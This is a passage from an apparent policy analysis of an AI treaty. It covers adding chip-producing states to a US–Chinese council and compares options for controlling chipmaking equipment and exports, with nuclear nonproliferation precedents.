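Scher and colleagues expect that their US–Chinese executive council may later include states with "specific leverage over AI development". They do not name any, though the description fits the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. They also want to keep the council small, because each additional government that must consent makes the agreement harder to change.

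India's experience suggests that governments value a seat for its own sake. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group eight years after gaining access to nuclear trade. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have a similar interest in a seat on a body that decided which ASML or Tokyo Electron machines needed a licence.

A council seat would work best as an inducement if a producer received it only on joining and could vote on control lists and inspection procedures but not veto them. The five producers and China would then make up the council. If each had a veto, a dispute over one factory could block any change. Taiwan's seat would be the hardest to arrange, and Beijing might accept it only on a technical committee.

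### The options compared

The speeds are judgements based on the cases above and on the earlier estimates for ratification.

| Option | Speed | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict condition | As slow as the slowest of the five; possibly never | Training, production and exports | High once in force |
| Supplier group | Some licences within months; agreed lists in 1–4 years | Exports only | Medium, because each government decides for itself |
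| Political declaration | Weeks to six months | Shared aims and definitions | Low |
| Staged entry | Core duties in 1–3 years under a willing US president; production articles later | Partial at first, then the same as a strict condition | High for the articles in force; uncertain for the rest |

Staged entry works well with a supplier group, which could restrict machines and memory while parliaments considered the treaty. The treaty's inspectors could later check the buyers. However, a producer might treat its place in the group as a substitute for ratification. The nuclear precedent is mixed, since Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty a year after the nuclear suppliers first met, but France waited 17 years. The chip producers could give the group's rules an expiry date, so that each government would have to renew them publicly or ratify.
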